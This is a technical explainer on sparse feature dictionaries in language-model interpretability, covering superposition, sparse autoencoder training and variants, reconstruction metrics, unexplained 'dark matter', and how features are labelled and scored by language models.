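# Sparse feature dictionaries: explaining language models by concepts rather than single neurons

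## What is a feature, and why look beyond single neurons?

A sparse feature dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers use to describe the internal state of a language model. While the model reads a text, its state at each word is a row of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number is often hard to interpret. Researchers use the dictionary to rewrite the row as a sum of a few entries, each of which ideally tracks one concept, such as coffee or Korean text. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It became popular after the older method of interpreting networks one neuron at a time proved difficult to apply to language models.

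### From token to prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each token starts out as a stored vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then goes through a series of layers, 48 in this model, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in terms of the residual stream. Because the layers only add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus every layer's contribution, so a researcher can examine what each layer added.

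A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its work on the residual stream h in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each token, then compares the current token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the current token's vector. For example, the vector for "bank" can pick up information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence.

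The MLP contains the neurons and works on each token's vector separately. Each neuron has a template, a list of weights as long as the residual vector. The neuron multiplies the template and the vector entry by entry, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has an output vector, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer and 307,200 in all. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the match scores into probabilities.

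Researchers had a good reason to start with neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate them all, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights and have exactly the same model. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Inside the MLP, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the computation. Elhage and colleagues call a set of coordinates with this property a privileged basis. It makes a concept more likely to line up with a neuron, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

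### Why researchers left single neurons

Researchers usually studied a neuron by collecting the inputs that activated it most strongly and looking for what they had in common. This sometimes worked very well, revealing neurons that detect curves in image models and neurons that track quotation marks or brackets in early text models. But for many neurons, the inputs had nothing in common. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a researcher learns rather little from knowing that one fired.

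Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can also make it seem easier to interpret than it is. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled texts from the whole range of activation strengths and had a blinded rater score how well a single explanation fitted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median dictionary entry learned from the same neurons scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small (162 neurons and dictionary entries together), the model had only one layer, and the rater was one of the authors, so the gap between the medians is better evidence than the exact scores.

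In a much larger test at OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 saw five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. A second GPT-4 call, given only the description, predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so it is about 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.

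The results were poor. OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

Even high scores overstated how well the descriptions fit the neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used newly written sentences to test 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored 0.8 or more. The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and only half of the phrases they fired on fit the description. For example, a neuron with the description "days of the week" did not fire on a mention of Thursday but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

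A neuron with a low score may still be meaningful, because GPT-4 may have explained it badly. OpenAI found that human descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's and that stronger explainers did better, and in 2026 some researchers renewed the case for single neurons with new evidence. But another experiment in the OpenAI study supported looking beyond single neurons. The team searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, whose activity GPT-4 could describe well. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, while the directions found by the search averaged 0.718. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised the same score used to judge them, and the model may not use a direction that is easy to describe. Still, the experiment showed that a layer full of hard-to-describe neurons can contain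 easily described directions.

### Concepts as directions

The idea behind such a search is the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues write it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector for one token, b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is a number that measures how active that direction is on this token. The directions stay the same for all texts and only the f's change. A neuron that stands for one concept is the special case in which d points exactly along that neuron's axis.

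In this hypothesis, "linear" means only that the active concepts add up to the activation vector. The network may first need any amount of nonlinear computation to work out from the text whether a concept is present. Elhage and colleagues think this linear format is natural for a neural network, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with a single weighted sum.

The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Researchers have since trained linear classifiers to read many concepts from activations, and have changed models' behaviour by adding a single direction to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues consider this good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, faces counterexamples: some concepts occupy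 several dimensions, and some computations rely on nonlinear structure. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

If concepts are directions, a layer doesn't need a separate neuron for each one. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, concepts with overlapping directions seem slightly active too.

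Elhage and colleagues showed in very small networks that training can produce this arrangement. One network compressed five inputs of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When all the inputs were usually active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rarer inputs interfered with each other less often, which made it worthwhile to store more of them.

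### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons, so an activation vector is a point in a plane, with the first neuron on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The model represents three concepts by directions of length 1: coffee at 45 degrees, Korean text at 165 degrees and legal language at 285 degrees. Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart.

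The horizontal neuron's value is 0.71 for coffee, −0.97 for Korean and 0.26 for legal language. After a ReLU, it fires for coffee and legal language, which are unrelated, so it is polysemantic. Someone who looked only at its strongest examples would see only coffee and label it a coffee neuron. The vertical neuron is also polysemantic, since it fires for coffee and Korean.

We can also measure the same vectors along the three concept directions instead of the two axes. This measurement is a projection, the dot product of the vector with each direction.

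| Active concepts | Activation vector | Coffee reading | Korean reading | Legal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coffee and Korean | (−0.26, 0.97) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three, equally | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is active, the interference in the other two projections is negative, so a ReLU removes it and leaves exactly 1, 0, 0. When two are active, the projections are still positive only for the right pair, but at half their true strength. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel, and the vector is the same as if the text contained none of them.

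The problem in the third row is more general, because adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the vector. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 give the same point as strengths of 2, 1 and 1, so the vector alone doesn't determine the strengths. It does if we know in advance that strengths are never negative and that at most two concepts are active at a time. The three directions cut the plane into three wedges, every point lies in one wedge or on its edge, and only one combination of the two bordering directions reaches it. So sparsity, the fact that few concepts are active at once, makes recovery possible. Mathematicians call the general problem compressed sensing. In a real model the directions are also unknown, and a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations.

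Whether large language models use superposition is still an open question. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also arise when it doesn't. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the prediction is always split between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although no two directions overlap. When the team trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.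 This was one reason they stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one concept, and began decomposing ordinary models after training instead. Barez and colleagues also call superposition a hypothesis for large models, and add that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

### Three meanings of "feature"

The literature uses the word "feature" loosely. It can mean a human concept, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, a direction that the model uses in its computation, or an entry in a dictionary that a researcher has trained. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to an old philosophical distinction between what a representation is about (its content) and what carries that content inside the system (its vehicle). Joshi, Mueller and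 colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find that the word is also applied to single neurons and parts of circuits, and consider the dictionary entry the dominant current usage. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively settled on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

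In this report, a feature is a dictionary entry, meaning a direction together with how strongly it is active on a given token. Many papers call this a "latent". A concept is a human idea. The distinction matters because training may produce a direction the model never uses, and a direction the model does use may not match any idea people have a word for. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they found similar features in separately trained models, which inclined them to think there is something real to find.

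## How is a sparse dictionary learned from a model's activations?

Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reproduce an activation vector using only a few of its hidden units at a time. The SAE usually has many more hidden units than the vector has entries, and each hidden unit becomes one feature. Researchers don't supply a list of concepts, so the features are whatever helps to rebuild the vectors from a few parts.

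### The training procedure

The team picks a place in the language model, runs the model over a large amount of text and saves the activation vector at that place for every token. Bricken and colleagues saved 8 billion vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the halfway point because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. Teams also rescale the vectors by a constant, because typical lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. The SAE then processes each vector without using those of neighbouring tokens, though some newer dictionaries relax this restriction.

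The SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The activation vector x has n entries, and the dictionary has M features. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row of n weights for each feature, and b_enc holds one constant per feature. The function σ sets most of the results to zero, giving the code f, which is the list of feature activations. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the decoder directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The second line is therefore the weighted sum of directions introduced earlier, with b_dec as the constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

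Training adjusts both matrices and the constants to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over the saved vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ is a number the team chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In the original version, σ is a ReLU and S(f) is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the feature activations. Halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction would then lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many teams prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

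This loss has no term for the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage, because researchers can then use a feature's effect on the output as a separate check on its meaning. For the same reason, a dictionary can contain directions that the model never uses.

### How a weak concept disappears

Take again the three directions at 120 degrees to each other, with d₁ for coffee, d₂ for Korean text and d₃ for legal language. Suppose a token is strongly about coffee and slightly Korean, so that x = 2d₁ + 0.2d₂. Let the encoder weights equal the directions, set all the constants to zero and use a ReLU. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so the encoder computes

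coffee: 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.9

Korean: 0.2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.8

legal: −0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −1.1

The ReLU turns this into the code (1.9, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is 1.9d₁. The error, 0.1d₁ + 0.2d₂, has a squared length of 0.03, compared with 3.64 for x itself. The code therefore explains 99.2% of the squared length, even though it no longer includes the Korean concept.

The code (2, 0.2, 0) would rebuild x exactly with these directions, so the error comes from the encoder. It computes only one weighted sum per feature, and coffee pushes the Korean sum below zero. Adding a constant of 1 to the Korean sum would give the right answer for this token, but the feature would then also fire at strength 1 when no concept is present. A trained encoder can do somewhat better, because its weights need not equal the decoder directions. For example, weights at right angles to the coffee direction could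 give the correct Korean strength here, but they would also double the interference from legal language.

Classical dictionary learning avoids the problem by searching for the best combination of directions separately for each vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a search might be powerful enough to recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so the features it can recover should be closer to those the model can access.

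### Choosing the active features

The L1 penalty is easy to optimise, but it penalises the strength of the active features, whereas researchers mainly want to limit their number. Suppose a token contains only coffee, at strength 2, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction. If the feature's activation is f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 1.8 instead of 2. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features even when it has found the correct ones. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants, including gated SAEs, which reduce shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applying the penalty only to the first.

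Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Researchers can also set L0, the average number of active features per token, directly. In the paper's 2024 preprint, the OpenAI team tested for shrinkage. They kept the directions and the set of active features fixed, then searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's own values for ReLU dictionaries, as expected from shrinkage, but not for TopK dictionaries. Correcting the activations closed only part of the gap in quality between the two, so shrinkage was not the only weakness of the ReLU method.

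A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or a name central to the sentence's meaning. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the average number of features per token instead. For a batch of n tokens, it pools all the feature activations and keeps the n × k largest, so one token can use many features and another very few.

JumpReLU also lets the number vary. It gives each feature its own threshold θ, which the SAE learns during training:

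JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. This count is hard to optimise because a small change in a threshold usually leaves it the same and occasionally switches a feature on or off. Training therefore uses an approximate slope, estimated from values close to the threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical report from Google, penalise the squared difference between the number of active features (L0) and a target, so that training settles near that target. They also penalise features that fire very often. With an aggressive version of this second penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

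Matryoshka training deals with a different problem. Sparsity can reward a dictionary for being too specific: one feature for "Korean legal text" is cheaper than two separate features for Korean and legal language, even if the two are more useful. Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

L = ‖x − x̂₍₁₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₂₎‖² + … + λ S(f)

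Here x̂₍₁₎ uses only a small first group of features, x̂₍₂₎ uses that group and some more, and the last reconstruction uses them all. The first group has to give a decent reconstruction by itself, which favours general features, and the later groups fill in detail. The method can be combined with any of the activation rules above. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, for instance, are JumpReLU SAEs with a Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), credits this loss with detecting more useful concepts and resolving certain flaws of the earlier Gemma Scope.

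### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

L0 measures sparsity. To measure the reconstruction, researchers usually calculate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation vector. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the mean gives 1. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

A few very large values can dominate this measure. If they account for 90% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs them perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance still explains 95%. Language models do produce such values, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives separate figures for total variance and "content" variance in 44 released dictionaries. Releases are also hard to compare because teams treat the outliers differently. For example, the Gemma Scope evaluations leave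 out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and the Qwen Scope team filters out activation vectors with a large norm.

To test more directly whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, researchers substitute it for the activation vector, run the remaining layers as usual and measure how much the next-token loss rises. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The rise in loss can differ between dictionaries that explain nearly the same share of the variance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a target L0 of 80 or 160. The higher L0 hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally preserved the model's predictions better. Apparently, some small parts of the activation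 vector strongly affect the output.

Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. In the residual stream, zeroing the activations erases all the information the model has gathered so far, so L_zero is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros and is 2.5 with the reconstruction. The dictionary has recovered 95% of the loss, but the rise from 2 to 2.5 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has dropped from 13.5% to 8.2%.

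Gao and colleagues proposed measuring the damage by how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss. Their largest dictionary, with 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4, scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The missing part of the reconstruction therefore matters for prediction. However, the 10% figure doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of the model's concepts, since the last improvements in loss take by far the most compute. Explanations that cover several layers may need several dictionaries, each with its own error.

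Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. The model's original neurons, for example, reconstruct the activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could assign a separate feature to every possible vector, which would give perfect reconstructions with one active feature per token but explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training and found none satisfactory, so they combined reconstruction error with how often features fired, tests on artificial data and their own inspection of the features. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues reported that the field still had no agreed measure.

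### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on their one-layer model and found that more training data made the features sharper. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It was unclear whether the approach would work on a model that people actually used.

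In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Some features responded to abstract concepts, such as errors in code, and many responded to the same concept in several languages. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text.

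However, about 65% of the largest dictionary's features were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the smallest. Once a feature stops firing, the ordinary loss provides no information on how to improve it. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with this by periodically resetting dead features to match vectors that the dictionary reconstructed badly.

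A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary for GPT-4, trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its 16 million features were dead. That left about 15 million working features, compared with roughly 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which had more features in total. They attribute the low share of dead features to two changes. They set each feature's initial encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the other features. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

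Anthropic and OpenAI did this work on models whose weights are not public, so most outside research depends on open releases. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covered the Gemma 2 models in 2024. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. For each layer, it has dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders, which imitate the MLP's computation. According to Google DeepMind, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters. Two sets of dictionaries for the Qwen models followed in 2026, *Qwen-Scope* and one by He and colleagues.

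| Release | Language models | Features per SAE | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, with further SAEs for the 4B and 8B models | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

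The largest dictionary size in Gemma Scope 2 is available only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. Users often must choose between several dictionaries for the same activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares Gemma Scope 2's small, medium and large sparsity settings, whose model cards list target L0 ranges of about 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150. A larger L0 usually gives a better reconstruction but leaves more features to inspect on each token. A larger dictionary tends to split broad features into narrower ones.

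### What the dictionary leaves out

Scaling results suggest that adding features to a dictionary would not eliminate its reconstruction error, so the error probably doesn't come only from concepts that the dictionary had no room for. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and it includes a part that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. Extrapolating from this formula, the error with 32 active features per token levels off at about 20% of the variance. The team suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse sum cannot capture efficiently.

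Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder, which they call dark matter. They calculated the error vector, x − x̂, for dictionaries of several sizes on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and tested how well a single matrix could predict it from x. In the coffee example, the prediction is perfect as long as coffee has more than twice the strength of Korean text, because the error is then the Korean strength times the fixed vector 0.5d₁ + d₂, which a matrix can compute from x. A predictable error is therefore a sign that the SAE consistently misses something present in the activations.

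In the real models, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger dictionaries made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the extra features did not simply fix the worst cases.

In the middle layers, the rest of the error, which the matrix could not predict, stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. Almost all the improvement from extra features therefore came from the predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and had features that were harder to interpret. This makes it less likely that the unpredictable part consists mainly of ordinary features that a bigger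 dictionary would capture. The unpredictable part also raised the next-token loss about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

The encoder causes some of the error, as in the coffee example, but apparently not much of the unpredictable part. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder's single pass with a search for better activations on each token, but this reduced the unpredictable error only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers helped more. In *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) hypothesizes that the inputs SAEs consistently miss may contain dense features, which are active on so many tokens that a method built on sparsity handles them badly.

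Researchers can also reduce the damage without finding the missing features. McDougall and colleagues briefly retrained some of their dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Engels instead kept the SAE fixed and retrained the language model around it, which removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss. After the language model is retrained, however, the features describe a slightly different model, which matters if the goal is to understand the original.

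The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction, x − x̂, can contain what a researcher is looking for. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B selects the output language when it translates. They took the residual vector at the end of a prompt that led to a good English translation and copied it into a prompt for a different language. From about layer 16, this usually switched the output to English, and adding one averaged direction had much the same effect. No set of features from the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary reproduced it. Editing features cannot change anything in x − x̂, so Qian and Scherrer treat reconstruction accuracy as a limit on what feature analysis can establish. They measure accuracy by length instead of squared length, which is stricter. The coffee reconstruction, at 99.2% of the squared length, would score only 91%.

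## How does a feature get its label?

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. Researchers then give each feature a label, a short description in ordinary language, usually by having a language model write one after showing it some texts on which the feature fired. A large dictionary has too many features for people to check by hand, so a language model normally tests the labels as well.

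### From activations to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for labeling features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They first ran the language model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. In a dictionary with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on this sample and so dropped out at this step.

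For each remaining feature, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature fired and lists the activations. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short description of what they have in common. The team estimated that labelling a million features would cost about $200 at 2024 prices.

A feature's label can depend on which excerpts the labelling model sees. One feature fired most strongly on the word "buffer". When the labelling model saw only the strongest examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A language model then used each label to predict whether the feature fired on unseen excerpts. It was right 74% of the time with the narrow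 label and 93% with the broader one. The feature apparently responds partly to a string of letters, which the strongest examples did not show.

Weak activations can also confuse the labelling model. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which was 89% accurate. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. Across more than 500 features, however, sampling from the whole range gave better labels on average.

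Many researchers still label features using only the examples that activate them most strongly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled all 36,864 features of a dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model, from the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly. Their prompt marked the relevant tokens with double angle brackets, and some of the labels describe tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", apparently because the labelling model treated the marks as part of the text. Paulo and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt not to mention the marks.

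### Scoring the label

If a label is right, a reader who knows only the label should be able to predict where the feature fires in new text. The three common scores test this in different ways, with a language model as the reader.

In simulation, the method OpenAI used for neurons, the scoring model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations. In detection, it reads a whole excerpt and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it reads an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers often report the last two as balanced accuracy:

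balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active texts judged correctly + share of inactive texts judged correctly)

Guessing gives 0.5.

Detection can miss errors about which token activates the feature, because the scoring model only has to recognise the right kind of text, while fuzzing can miss errors about context, because the relevant words are already marked. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since the scoring model recognised marked verbs such as "is needed", but only 0.43 on detection, since such verbs appear almost everywhere. Another label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scoring model could recognise a marked address but not predict which parts of it activated the feature.

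Simulation is the most demanding of the three, but the correlation depends heavily on the largest activations. If a feature fires on anything to do with breakfast, but much more strongly on coffee, a model that is shown only the strongest examples labels it "coffee".

| Text | Actual activation | Activation predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| a cup of black coffee | 10 | 10 |
| the espresso machine | 9 | 9 |
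| a pot of green tea | 2 | 0 |
| toast with jam | 1 | 0 |
| breakfast at seven | 1 | 0 |
| a football match | 0 | 0 |
| last year's tax return | 0 | 0 |
| the north wall | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, although the label is wrong about three of the five texts on which the feature fires. Detection can also miss the error, since the label gets a perfect score if the test contains only the two strongest texts and the three inactive ones. With all eight texts, the label matches two of the five active ones and none of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.7. The error matters to someone who treats any activation as a sign of coffee, though it may not matter to someone who only looks at strong activations.

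The choice of inactive texts also matters. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a randomly chosen inactive text usually has nothing in common with the active ones. It can't show, for instance, whether a feature fires on every mention of "bank" or only on river banks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder inactive texts, which activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction. It also takes its labelling and test excerpts from separate articles and has two language models from different companies test each other's labels.

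Testing labels carefully can cost more than producing them. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the researchers paid about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels with detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring by simulation costs at least five times as much as these methods.

### How much a score can show

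A high score doesn't always depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels and example texts. The software that prepared the tests had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active texts and 3.6 in inactive ones. Chen wrote a rule that uses the number of marks but not the label. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features of GPT-2 small when given the number of marks in the inactive texts, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A version without this information still reached 0.905.

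The language models had not necessarily used the same shortcut. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the Llama model's accuracy stayed about the same. The labels were also informative. On excerpts cut at random places, simulation with one scoring model gave an average correlation of 0.331 when it used the correct labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. This comparison is a better test of the labels than a score of 0.8 or 0.9 alone. Chen recommends always reporting the best score that a rule can achieve without reading the labels.

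Scores are also unreliable for comparing dictionaries. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type or size of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many features were fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features in one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another, so picking features by score may be largely random.

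Detection was the most stable score in these experiments, while fuzzing was unreliable in every condition, even when only the wording of the label changed. But Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of labels, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for the other two scores. The studies used different models and test procedures, and neither result justifies relying on fuzzing alone.

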